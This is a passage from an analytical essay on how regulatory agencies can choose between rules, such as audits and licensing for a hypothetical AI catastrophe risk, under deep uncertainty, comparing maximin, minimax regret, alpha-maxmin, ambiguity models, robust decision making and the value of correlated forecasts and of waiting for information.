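Sunstein has changed his emphasis on this question. In *Laws of Fear*, he calls maximin appealing "whenever uncertainty is present". In *Maximin* (2020), he calls it "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general but attractive under certain conditions, including Knightian uncertainty. He sets out the case most fully in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024).

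The argument starts from three conditions under which the philosopher John Rawls thought maximin was suitable. The chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above what maximin guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner used these conditions to defend a version of the precautionary principle. In his example, option A brings either $100 or being shot, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the probabilities should take B. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, so that a disaster can't decide the choice just because someone can imagine it.

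Critics say this is trivial, since anyone would give up $50 to avoid a possible shooting. Sunstein agrees that real precautions are rarely so cheap. Economists also object that maximin makes sense only for people with infinite risk aversion, who would refuse any gain, however large and likely, to avoid a minute chance of disaster. Sunstein replies that this objection depends on the chooser knowing that the chance is minute, which people don't know under Knightian uncertainty. He accepts the objection when the uncertainty has limits, for example when an agency knows that the probability lies between 0.02 and 0.05 percent, and he thinks most regulatory problems have such limits. The invented example has them too, so his reply is a weaker defense of maximin there than it would be if the probability could be anything.

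For practical decisions, he proposes that an agency ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what it would lose by guarding against the worst case. Suppose one option could turn out anywhere from −5 to 10 and another from −6 to 15. An agency following maximin would choose the first. That is sensible if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but not if it is trivial and the extra 5 at the top is valuable. An agency can often answer such questions without knowing any probabilities.

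Sunstein sees three situations in which maximin causes serious trouble:

- The precautions are very costly. He imagines a society facing many possible catastrophes of unknown probability and as many lesser hazards with known probabilities of up to 90 percent. If it spends heavily to eliminate the first catastrophe, it may have nothing left for the hazards that are almost certain to occur.
- The precautions remove large benefits. Aggressive regulation of genetically modified food might deprive very poor people of a cheap source of nutrition, and eliminating every worst case from AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains in health and income.
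- The precautions create uncertain risks of their own. Suppose licensing might drive the dangerous work abroad and raise the probability of catastrophe from 10 to 11 percent. Its worst total expected loss would then be $1,160 billion, worse than doing nothing.

If only the low and high cases are credible, Sunstein's questions favour licensing, which lowers the worst expected loss by $380 billion more than audits do and risks wasting about $60 billion. If the mixed case is also credible, they favour audits, because the worst results are then almost the same and licensing still costs far more. Sunstein ends by saying that if people take too many precautions against genuine catastrophes, "so be it", which is hard to reconcile with his example of the society that spends everything on the first few.

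Sunstein has also proposed a Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, and *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Farber, 2022) describes several versions of it. The weakest only requires regulators to take very unlikely catastrophes into account. A stronger one requires them to buy a margin of safety, as people buy insurance, with the size of the margin depending on its price. The strongest requires them to find the worst case and try to eliminate it, which Sunstein thinks makes sense only sometimes. The middle version seems the most useful for a rule like licensing because it makes the price part of the decision, though it doesn't specify how much insurance is enough.

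### Minimax regret

An option's regret is how far it falls short of the best option in the same case. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. Audits are best in the low case, where licensing has a regret of $59.91 billion. Licensing is best in the high case, where audits have a regret of $380 billion.

| | No rule | Audit rule | Licensing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
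| Regret, low case | 0.01 | 0 | 59.91 |
| Regret, high case | 480 | 380.01 | 0 |
| Largest regret | 480 | 380.01 | 59.91 |

The agency should therefore choose licensing. The result is the same whether it uses net benefit or total loss, because regret compares options within a case and the baseline cancels out. Adding the mixed case doesn't change the result, because licensing falls short of audits, the best option in that case, by only about $10 billion. Even if every quantity could take any value in its range independently of the others, the largest regret would be about $430 billion for audits and $60 billion for licensing.

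Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, is the criterion's main advocate for public policy. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (2025), he argues that a policy with a small maximum regret is close to the best choice whatever the truth is. Maximin does not guarantee this, though it agrees with minimax regret in special situations, notably when the best achievable result is the same in every case. In the invented example, the smallest achievable loss is $0.99 billion in the low case and $520 billion in the high case, so the two criteria can easily disagree.

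A planner who may treat similar people or firms differently can reduce the maximum regret further by diversifying. Suppose the agency licenses a share *d* of the firms and audits the rest, with costs and risks proportional to those shares. The regret is $59.91*d* billion in the low case and $380.01(1 − *d*) billion in the high case. The maximum regret is lowest when the two are equal, at *d* = 0.86, where it is $51.8 billion instead of the $59.9 billion from licensing every firm. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives the general formula. If *A* and *B* are the largest regrets of two options, mixing them can lower the maximum regret from the smaller of *A* and *B* to *AB*/(*A* + *B*).

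A mixture like this may be sensible for medical treatments, because harm to one patient doesn't usually spread to the rest. It is less suitable for catastrophes. If the most dangerous work moved to the firms that didn't need a licence, licensing 86 percent of firms could remove much less than 86 percent of the risk that licensing all of them would remove.

Minimax regret has other awkward features. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) studies policy choices in which even unlimited data would not fully reveal which option is better. When this problem is severe enough, infinitely many policies minimise the maximum regret, and all of them sometimes choose at random. An agency would have trouble defending a random choice in court. Maximin does worse in the same setting, since a planner can satisfy it while ignoring all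 the data.

A more familiar objection to minimizing the largest regret is that an option nobody chooses can change the result. Suppose option A has a net benefit of 10 in one case and 0 in another, and option B has 4 and 5. The largest regret is 5 for A and 6 for B, so A wins. If option C is added, with 0 and 8, the largest regrets become 8 for A, 6 for B and 10 for C, so B wins. An official who prefers B could get it selected by adding C to the list.

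Manski, in *Partial Prescriptions for Decisions with Partial Knowledge*, replies that a planner must choose reasonably from the options it actually has, and need not be consistent across lists it might have had. This is a fair answer when the options are fixed, but agencies draw up their own lists of alternatives, so someone should check whether removing a losing option changes the winner. In the invented example, removing the option of doing nothing leaves the winner the same.

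In *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022) applied minimax regret to climate policy, treating both the correct climate model and the discount rate as unknown within a range. Their analysis pointed to a discount rate of 2 percent, the same as the default in the 2023 revision of Circular A-4.

### Alpha-maxmin

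Alpha-maxmin gives weight to both ends of the range. It scores each option by α times its worst expected outcome plus (1 − α) times its best, so α = 1 is maximin and α = 0 considers only the best case. On total loss with the low and high cases, the scores are:

- no rule: 1 + 999α
- audits: 0.99 + 899.02α
- licensing: 60.9 + 459.1α

The agency chooses the option with the lowest score. Licensing scores lower than audits when 439.92α is more than 59.91, which means α is above about 0.14, so even a fairly optimistic agency would choose licensing. On net benefit, licensing wins only when α is below about 0.86. Pessimism favours licensing when the agency is worried about disaster, but counts against it when the worry is waste. Licensing wins on both measures for any α between about 0.14 and 0.86.

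Farber prefers this criterion to the others he surveys, although he thinks no single method is best for every problem. An official has to decide only which best and worst outcomes are plausible enough to consider, and how optimistic or pessimistic the agency should be in weighing them. Politicians, journalists and the public can understand these questions, and the answers show where the agency has made a value judgement, which a complicated model might hide. Under this criterion, unlike maximin, losing a very good outcome counts against a precaution.

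The arithmetic is easy to follow, but the result depends on the two extremes, which are hard to estimate. If the agency raised the largest possible loss from $10 trillion to $20 trillion, licensing would score better at any α above 0.07 instead of 0.14. There is also no accepted way to choose α, so an agency that set it after seeing the scores could usually justify whichever rule it already preferred.

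The score also ignores every outcome between the best and the worst. When the agency adds the mixed case, the worst total loss under licensing becomes $960 billion and the best remains $60.9 billion. The high case, in which licensing saves $480 billion, no longer affects licensing's score, and audits have the better score for every α. Farber mentions a variant that adds a third term, the expected value of the better-understood middle of the range. This would help an agency that knew the probabilities in the middle, but for many catastrophes agencies don't know them.

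All three criteria require a sharp line between cases that count and cases that don't. In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) propose replacing that line with a degree of membership between 0 and 1 for each case. Unlike probabilities, these degrees need not add up to 1. An agency could give the low case a membership of 1 and the high case less, then multiply each regret by the membership of its case. Licensing would still have the smallest maximum regret unless the high case's membership fell below about 0.16.

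Dominitz and Manski show that minimax regret gives sensible results with such weights, but that maximin often doesn't. For example, a case with zero membership should not affect the choice, but if every outcome is a gain, multiplying that case's gains by zero makes them the worst results, which are the ones maximin uses to compare options. The proposal is new, and they acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether decision makers will find it useful. Choosing between memberships of 0.1 and 0.2 could be as hard as deciding whether to include the case.

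### Should the agency simply average?

Bayesians think the agency should give every case a probability and choose the option with the best expected result. In the invented example, licensing beats audits if the high case has a probability above 14 percent and the low case has the rest. An agency that chooses audits on costs and benefits alone acts as if the high case's probability were below 14 percent. Milton Friedman, following the statistician Leonard Savage, held that people may be treated as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, which leaves no separate kind of uncertainty to which probabilities don't apply.

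The other criteria also contain something like a probability. If options are judged by total loss, every option does worst in the high case, so the α in alpha-maxmin has the same effect as the probability of that case. With two options and two cases, minimax regret always picks the option with the higher expected net benefit when the two cases are equally likely. A Bayesian can fairly ask why an agency that refuses to name a probability should accept 50 percent without justifying it.

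Sunstein answers that an observer can infer probabilities from anyone's choices, even those of his Labrador retrievers, but that this doesn't make the probabilities well founded. He cites the philosopher Jon Elster, who pointed out that a political scientist could be pressed to estimate the chance that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, though nobody would act on the estimate. Sunstein is right that a probability inferred from a choice can't also justify that choice.

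The agency therefore needs another source for the probabilities. A traditional answer, the principle of insufficient reason, treats possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them. Sunstein calls this essentially arbitrary, and the invented example supports him because the result depends on how the agency spreads its belief, just as the licensing result depended on the kind of midpoint. If the agency spreads its belief evenly over each range, the expected net benefit is about $43 billion for licensing and $21 billion for audits. If it instead treats a probability between 0.1 and 1 percent as just as likely as one between 1 and 10 percent, and spreads its belief about the loss in the same way, the expected net benefit is −$15 billion for licensing and $6 billion for audits, making audits the better option. Both calculations also depend on the choice to treat the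 quantities as independent.

Averaging is therefore a good method when the agency has evidence for its weights, such as a better record for one model than another. Without such evidence, the agency should report the probability of the high case at which the choice changes, here 14 percent, before it reports any average. Readers can then judge whether the high case is more or less likely than that. They don't need a view on every value in the range, but they do have to accept the two cases as a fair summary of it.

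### Smooth ambiguity

A well-known experiment named after Daniel Ellsberg suggests that people treat unknown probabilities differently from known ones. One urn holds equal numbers of red and blue balls, and another holds both colours in unknown proportions. Most people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour they are betting on. No single probability can explain this, because someone who thinks the second urn has fewer red balls than blue should prefer that urn when betting on blue. Farber finds aversion to unknown probabilities more reasonable outside the laboratory. If two models of a danger disagree completely, both may be wrong.

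Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, describe a decision maker who assigns weights to the models but is also averse to not knowing which is right. Their formula scores an option as

*V* = E_μ[φ(E_π[*u*])]

The calculation has four steps.

1. List the probability models π that might be correct. These could be the forecasts of different experts.
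2. For each model, calculate the option's expected utility E_π[*u*]. The function *u* gives the value of each outcome and reflects attitudes to ordinary risk.
3. Transform each result with the function φ, which reflects attitudes to uncertainty about the models. If φ curves downwards, bad results lose more than equally large good results gain.
4. Average the transformed results, using weights μ for how credible each model is.

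Suppose an agency treats the low and high cases as two models and gives the high case a weight of 10 percent. Averaged with these weights, the total expected loss is $91 billion with audits and $107 billion with licensing, so a Bayesian would choose audits. Now suppose the agency is averse to uncertainty about which model is right, as described by φ(*x*) = −e^(−*x*/1000), where *x* is minus the total expected loss in billions of dollars. It would regard an even chance between models with expected losses of zero and $1,000 billion as being as bad as a certain loss of $620 billion. By the same measure, audits are as bad as a certain loss of $137 billion and licensing as bad as one of $118 billion, so the agency chooses licensing. With half as much aversion, audits and licensing almost tie.

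A linear φ gives the same choices as Bayesian averaging, and extreme ambiguity aversion leads to maximin applied to expected utility. This approach has the advantage of keeping the weights separate from the aversion, so two officials can agree on how credible the models are while one is more cautious than the other. Klibanoff and colleagues point out that in the older maximin model, a wide set of probabilities might mean that the official knows little or is cautious, and nobody can tell which.

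The agency still has to choose the list of models, the weights and the curve. Farber's main reservation is that an agency may be unable to assign the weights, in which case the method is better suited to situations where all the possible models are known and the only doubt is which one is correct. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, have since given the theory a new foundation and studied a special case in which the decision maker believes that data could reveal the correct model. That belief would be hard to defend for a catastrophe that can happen only once. An agency that can defend its weights but worries that they may be wrong could use the method to see how much aversion would change its choice.

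### Robust decision making

In robust decision making, the agency starts with a policy and looks for the conditions in which it would fail, instead of first agreeing on probabilities. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the method, which Lempert (2014) describes in *Embedding (some) benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with deep uncertainty*. The method needs a computer model that links actions to consequences, a range for each uncertain input, one or more policies, and a standard for success, such as benefits exceeding costs.

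1. Officials and other interested parties agree on the goals, options and uncertainties.
2. Analysts run the model for hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different set of assumptions.
3. They search the results for the few conditions that best separate success from failure. Lempert calls this "scenario discovery".
4. Decision makers judge whether those conditions are likely enough to matter and compare the options. They can then design a better policy and repeat the process.

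Lempert and two colleagues used it to study whether the Port of Los Angeles should protect a container terminal against an extra metre or so of sea-level rise at its next upgrade. Protection would add about 1 percent to the cost of the upgrade but would be far more expensive at any other time. The team tested 500 futures that differed in the speed and timing of abrupt sea-level rise, storminess, the terminal's lifetime and the flood risk its managers would accept. Protection failed the cost-benefit test in about two-thirds of them, but in a few it saved up to 20 times its cost.

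Protection mostly paid off when the sea rose abruptly and soon, storms became significantly worse, and the terminal lasted at least 50 years. Protection would be worthwhile only if the port thought this combination more than 7 percent likely. Expert assessments put the sea-level condition at 14 to 16 percent, so the other two would need a joint probability of roughly 44 to 50 percent. Lempert gives 67 percent, which is about what each would need if they were independent and equally likely. No earlier terminal at the port had lasted that long, and the available studies did not support such a large increase in storminess. Lempert concludes that the port could reasonably decline to protect this terminal, though protection might be worthwhile for another of its four assets.

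A small version of the method, applied to the invented example, combines the lowest and highest values of the probability, the loss, the share of risk removed and the cost, which gives 16 futures. The audit rule passes in all of them. Licensing fails in all eight with the low probability and passes in five of the others, including all four that combine the high probability with the high loss. If those four futures are equally likely, and so are the other twelve, licensing is better than no rule when the combination of high probability and high loss is more than about 10 percent likely. To beat an audit rule that removes 7.5 percent of the risk, the combination has to be about 15 percent likely.

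The port team also assumed equal likelihood to obtain its 7 percent threshold, so the method postpones the choice of probabilities but doesn't avoid it. Analysts also have to choose the ranges, the model and the meaning of "robust". Lempert defines a robust policy either as one that does well enough across many futures or as one that gives up some performance under the best estimate to depend less on assumptions that could be wrong. The audit rule meets the first definition, but an agency that checked only that definition would not find out whether it was giving up several hundred billion dollars in the high case.

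The method also takes more computing and more complete models than an ordinary analysis, and Lempert considers the extra work unnecessary when probabilities are well known. Researchers have tested only parts of it. In one experiment, people preferred a display of results over the whole range of plausible probabilities to a ranking based on the best estimate. In another study, participants generally understood the scenarios that the computer search produced. Neither study showed that people made better decisions.

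The method's most practical advantage may be its fourth step, which lets the agency look for options nobody proposed at the start. The agency could adopt audits now, use them to collect evidence on the probability and the possible loss, and draft a licensing rule to introduce if both turn out to be high. Lempert finds that policies designed to change with new information are often more robust than fixed ones, though they can be hard to carry out. This policy would also leave the country protected only by audits until the evidence arrived.

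## How much does agreement among forecasters prove, and when is it worth waiting for more?

An agency that adopts audits while it studies the danger has to decide what to study and for how long. The easiest step is to ask more experts for forecasts. Even if most of them agree, that doesn't settle the probability, because they may agree only because they all make the same mistake.

### How many independent forecasters is a panel worth?

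Suppose *n* forecasters estimate the same quantity. Each forecast equals the true value plus an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of *r*. The variance of the sum of the errors is the sum of all their variances and covariances. There are *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *r*σ². Dividing by *n*² gives

variance of the average = [*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*σ²] / *n*² = *r*σ² + (1 − *r*)σ²/*n*

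Adding forecasters shrinks the term with *n* towards zero but doesn't change the other term, *r*σ², just as adding thermometers doesn't reduce the 2-degree error in the first section.

If the errors were independent, *m* forecasters would give a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two variances equal gives the effective number of forecasters:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

When *r* is positive, this number never exceeds 1/*r*. The formula comes from *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985), which calls such upper limits "remarkably low".

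| Forecasters | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 200 | 200 | 9.6 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Upper limit | none | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.3, ten forecasters provide as much information as 2.7 independent ones. The next ninety add the equivalent of only about 0.6 more, and doubling the panel to 200 adds almost nothing. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, call it surprising that another correlated expert usually adds very little information. *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) reports that the average forecast of American professional economic forecasters becomes more accurate as the group grows, but with sharply diminishing gains, and that a model with equally correlated errors reproduces this pattern.

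Adding one source whose errors are as large as a panel member's but independent of the panel's raises the effective number from 3.3 to 4.3. To get this gain, the agency has to give the new source a weight of about 23 percent. If it averages all 101 numbers equally, the new source gets a weight of 1 percent and the effective number stays at 3.3. A less accurate source can also help. An independent source with errors three times as large as a panel member's adds 0.11, which is more than the 0.08 that an unlimited number of extra forecasters of the original kind could add.

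Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, conclude that the best person to add to a group is the one who differs most from the others, even if that person is less skilled. Errors that tend to go in opposite directions cancel more than independent errors do. The average of two forecasts whose errors have a correlation of −0.5 is as accurate as the average of four independent forecasts.

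Finding the right weights is harder in practice because the agency has to estimate each forecaster's skill and the correlations between forecasters. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* notes that these estimates introduce errors, which may explain why simple averages often do better when there are few past forecasts. A reasonable compromise is to group forecasts by the data and methods behind them, average within each group, and then average across groups, so that a hundred people relying on the same model count as one source.

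### Close agreement can be a bad sign

Log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), are a convenient way to measure errors in small probabilities. A probability of 2 percent has odds of 1 to 49 and log-odds of −3.89. An error of 1.5 in log-odds multiplies or divides the odds by about 4.5, so a forecaster who is off by that much when the true probability is 2 percent will say either 0.5 or 8.4 percent.

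Suppose 100 forecasters give a median probability of 2 percent, which is also their average in log-odds (−3.89), and each forecaster's error has a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the average is 1.5/√100, or 0.15. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the average and converting back to probabilities gives a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.7 percent. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.3, the standard error is 1.5 × √(0.3 + 0.7/100), or 0.83, and the range is 0.4 to 9.4 percent.

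| Error correlation | About two-thirds of forecasts lie between | 95% range for the true probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% and 8.4% | 1.5% to 2.7% |
| 0.3 | 0.6% and 6.7% | 0.4% to 9.4% |
| 0.9 | 1.3% and 3.2% | 0.1% to 25% |

If the variance of each forecaster's error stays at σ², a higher correlation *r* between the errors makes the forecasts agree more closely, but the agency learns less from them about the truth. The forecasts differ only because of the part of each error that isn't shared, which has a variance of (1 − *r*)σ². The shared part moves all the forecasts by the same amount, so it doesn't affect their spread.

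An individual error of 1.5 may be too low. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts gave probabilities of extinction from AI between 0.25 and 12 percent. If their forecasts were roughly normal in log-odds, they were more than twice as spread out as those in the middle row of the table.

Shared errors also raise the mean probability. The 0.4 to 9.4 percent range extends much further above 2 percent than below it, so the mean is about 2.7 percent, compared with 2.0 percent if the errors are independent. The expected benefit of a rule therefore rises by more than a third, although the forecasts haven't changed.

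This result needs several assumptions:

- The errors are normally distributed in log-odds, and the agency knows their size and correlation.
- They are as likely to be too high as too low. If the forecasters tend to exaggerate rare dangers, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect, the whole range should move down.
- The agency had no earlier view of the probability. If it had good reasons to expect something well below 2 percent, it should give them more weight when the forecasters' errors are shared, because the panel is then weaker evidence. The mean could fall instead of rising.

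The last assumption is probably the least realistic, so an agency shouldn't automatically raise its estimate when it doubts its forecasters. The widening of the range depends less on that assumption, though strong earlier evidence would also limit the widening. But the range depends heavily on *r*, and Winkler's *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* reports that combined forecasts are quite sensitive to the assumed dependence when errors are normal.

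### Correlated forecasts are not the same as correlated errors

Forecasters can agree closely across many questions even when their errors are independent, so their agreement doesn't measure *r*, the correlation between their errors. Suppose two people forecast the temperature every day for a year. The true temperature has a standard deviation of 9 degrees over the year, and each forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 3 degrees and are independent of the other's. The forecasts then have a correlation of 81/(81 + 9), or 0.9, because both forecasters know that summer is warmer than winter. An analyst who used 0.9 as the error correlation would treat 100 such forecasts as equivalent to 1.1 independent forecasts, even though all 100 have independent errors.

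*Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) models how similar information leads experts to similar opinions. It cites correlations between experts of 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine. When 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast advertising from the same five pieces of information, their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Broomell and Budescu conclude that consulting many experts is often not worthwhile.

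They use the same formula as Clemen and Winkler, but with the correlation between opinions, so the result measures something different. It is the group average's correlation with the truth divided by a single expert's, squared. The temperature forecasters already follow the truth so closely that averaging can hardly improve that correlation, even though it would almost eliminate their remaining errors. An agency setting a range for a probability needs to know about those errors. The correlation between the 2022 tournament's forecasts of different dangers also doesn't show how far anyone was from the truth.

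A researcher can measure error correlation directly only by comparing forecasters' errors on many questions with known answers. No such answers exist for a catastrophe that has never happened, and waiting won't supply them, because even a century without the catastrophe would be compatible with many probabilities. If it does happen, the agency will learn the outcome too late to use it, and a single event can't reveal a correlation.

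An agency can still look at what the forecasters have in common. Suppose each forecaster averages ten equally informative studies. Three of the studies are the same for everyone, and the other seven differ. If the studies' errors are independent, the forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.3. Real overlap is rarely this easy to count. Broomell and Budescu quote an earlier list of reasons experts' opinions correlate, which includes shared data, similar professional training, published reports and open discussion. In their model, the correlation between the pieces of information matters most, and giving everyone more of the same information makes their opinions more alike.

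Discussion can help forecasters correct each other's errors, but it can also make them more similar. Davis-Stober and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw others' predictions gave more correlated answers, and the group's performance could suffer. The agency should therefore collect forecasts both before and after discussion, and ask which data, models and earlier forecasts each person relied on. If everyone relied on the same source, the agency should assume a high correlation even if it can't calculate one.

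### What happened when forecasts could be checked

Some short-range questions from the 2022 tournament now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares forecasts with outcomes on 38 of the 172 questions. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

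| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Advances in language models drove all four results, so they are not independent evidence that the superforecasters misjudged AI. If they were independent, the superforecasters' figures would put the probability of all four at about 1 in 32,000, which would be overwhelming evidence of misjudgment. With a shared cause, that probability could be as high as 2.3 percent (the Fréchet upper bound), the smallest of the four figures, which was for the Olympiad result. The four results together may therefore be little stronger evidence than the Olympiad result alone.

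They still suggest a shared error, since two groups with different backgrounds were wrong in the same direction. Both groups also erred on climate technology, where they were too optimistic. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 320,000 tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the experts expected 600,000, but the actual figure was about 10,000. A general tendency to expect too much or too little from technology can't explain both errors.

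Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual performance, so the forecasters did not all make the same errors. But the medians were no more accurate than extending past trends, and there was only weak evidence that they were more accurate than assuming no change. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't occur, which suit these simple methods.

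Climate modellers face a similar problem because research centres borrow code and whole components from each other. If several models represent clouds in the same mistaken way, their agreement about future warming is weaker evidence than agreement among independent models would be. The modellers can at least measure each model's errors against decades of temperature and rainfall records. But errors that hardly matter in today's climate could matter more in a much warmer one.

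This evidence is harder to apply to forecasts of catastrophe. The benchmark results show that forecasters can share an error about how fast AI improves. A forecast of extinction also depends on whether developers would keep control of the systems and how governments would respond, and none of the AI results above tested those judgements. Faster progress gives some reason to think the superforecasters' extinction estimates were too low, because they gave higher estimates when they assumed that powerful AI would arrive by 2070. But this holds only if they were right about how such AI affects the risk of extinction.

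The agency also can't solve the problem by listening only to the most accurate forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their views on long-range risks. Superforecasters and experts disagreed widely about extinction but were almost equally accurate on short-range questions. The tournament's next large set of answers is due in 2030 and will mostly concern capabilities, climate and ordinary disasters. An agency can use such results to show that forecasters share errors often enough for its analysis to allow for them, but not to estimate how correlated their errors are when they forecast a catastrophe.

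### What is it worth to know more?

The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after learning something instead of before, so it depends on whether the information could change the decision. The audit rule passes the cost-benefit test at every credible probability. A better estimate of the probability therefore has no value for choosing between audits and no rule, though it could be very valuable for choosing between audits and licensing.

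More uncertainty can make information more valuable. Hammitt and Shlyakhter describe a standard definition in which one quantity is more uncertain than another with the same average if it equals the other plus random noise. Such noise doesn't change a rule's expected value, but it could make studying the probability more worthwhile if it made the study more likely to change the decision.

Waiting for information has drawbacks, but it can also keep choices open. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that an irreversible choice gives up the chance to use what people learn later. For example, a developer who leaves a valley wild this year can still flood it for a dam next year, but can't easily restore it once it is flooded. Economists call the value of keeping such a choice open "option value". It exists even for someone who doesn't mind risk, because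 learning more before choosing can help them avoid a mistake.

Adopting a rule against catastrophe and waiting to adopt one may both have irreversible consequences. The catastrophe could happen while the agency waits, and firms may be unable to recover what they spent to comply if the agency later repeals the rule. Dudley, Pérez and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Benefit-Cost Analysis for Uncertain Futures*, cite Sunstein's view that regulators should consider paying to stay flexible while they learn. They also cite research by Viscusi and colleagues showing that regulators who take precautions can increase risk by undervaluing what people learn through trial and error. Neither argument determines in general whether an agency should act now or wait.

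The audit and licensing rules show the tradeoff between the two kinds of irreversibility. Suppose audits are already in force and the agency is considering replacing them with licensing. Over ten years, licensing would be $380 billion better than audits in the high case and about $60 billion worse in the low case. A two-year study would reveal which case is true.

In the high case, licensing would prevent an extra $400 billion of expected losses, spread evenly over the ten years, so a two-year delay permanently gives up $80 billion of protection. Firms might have to pay the whole cost of licensing at the start, for example to rebuild their laboratories, or they might pay it in equal yearly amounts. With yearly payments, the agency can repeal the rule after two years and save the rest of the cost. The table shows results in billions of dollars relative to keeping only the audits, with a 20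 percent probability of the high case.

| Choice | High case | Low case | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| License now, firms pay at the start | 380 | −60 | 28 |
| Wait and learn, firms pay at the start | 300 | 0 | 60 |
| License now, firms pay yearly | 380 | −12 | 66 |
| Wait and learn, firms pay yearly | 304 | 0 | 61 |

When firms pay at the start, waiting is $32 billion better than acting now. Learning the answer immediately would be worth $48 billion to the agency, because it would avoid a 4-in-5 chance of wasting $60 billion. Waiting two years for the answer reduces that value by $16 billion, because it carries a 1-in-5 chance of losing $80 billion of protection. Waiting is still better as long as the probability of the high case is below about 43 percent.

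When firms pay yearly, acting now is better at any probability above about 14 percent, the same threshold as when the agency could not learn more. The agency can judge each year's costs and protection separately, so it loses nothing by starting early and stopping if the study shows the danger is small. It should therefore look for ways to make a rule's costs reversible, such as temporary licences or shared facilities that firms can rent, before it decides to wait.

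The result also depends on when the danger comes. If half of the ten-year danger fell in the first two years, waiting would lose $200 billion of protection in the high case. Acting now would then be better whenever the high case had a probability above 23 percent, even if the whole cost were due at the start. If most of the danger comes later, there is more time to learn, but a rule that takes years to work has to start earlier.

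The example assumes that the study is always right. If it can be wrong, but is equally accurate in either case, and the agency acts on the result, the study must be right more than about 70 percent of the time for waiting to beat licensing now when firms pay at the start. An agency that expects a less accurate study should act on what it already knows.

### When more forecasts are not worth the delay

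Before waiting for new information, the agency can assess how much it is likely to change the agency's estimate. In the earlier example, 100 forecasters with an error correlation of 0.3 gave a median of 2 percent and a mean probability of 2.7 percent. Suppose a rule breaks even at a probability of 4 percent. The rule fails on current evidence, and the agency is considering asking another 100 forecasters of the same kind.

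The new forecasts share the old ones' common error, so they reduce only the individual errors. The variance of the average is 0.6908 with 100 forecasters and 0.6829 with 200, so the change in the average has a standard deviation of √(0.6908 − 0.6829), or about 0.09 in log-odds. The new mean would have a 95 percent chance of lying between about 2.3 and 3.2 percent. The rule would almost certainly still fail, so the new forecasts are nearly worthless for this decision. If the rule's breakeven probability were 1 percent, it would pass on current evidence, and waiting for these forecasts would only delay protection.

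Adding one independent source with the same individual error would typically move the average by 0.4 in log-odds. The new mean could plausibly rise to about 5 percent, enough to change the decision on the rule that breaks even at 4 percent. But if the average stayed at 2 percent, the new source would narrow the range for the probability only from 0.4–9.4 percent to about 0.5–7.8 percent. An agency that won't act until the range is narrow could wait a very long time.

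Waiting costs $40 billion a year if the danger is high, or an average of $8 billion a year if the probability of high danger is 20 percent. If the agency already favours licensing, each year of delay is justified only if the information gained improves its later decision by at least $8 billion on average. Another survey of forecasters who have all read the same reports is unlikely to be worth that much. If the agency can conduct the survey while the rule is in force, it doesn't need to delay the rule.

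The economist Li Gan derives a related condition for delaying the development of AI. In the model of Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a pause gives safety research time to reduce the danger from every later AI system, but the existing system remains dangerous in the meantime. If development later resumes on the same path, a short pause reduces the total danger when

*m* × *A* > *w*

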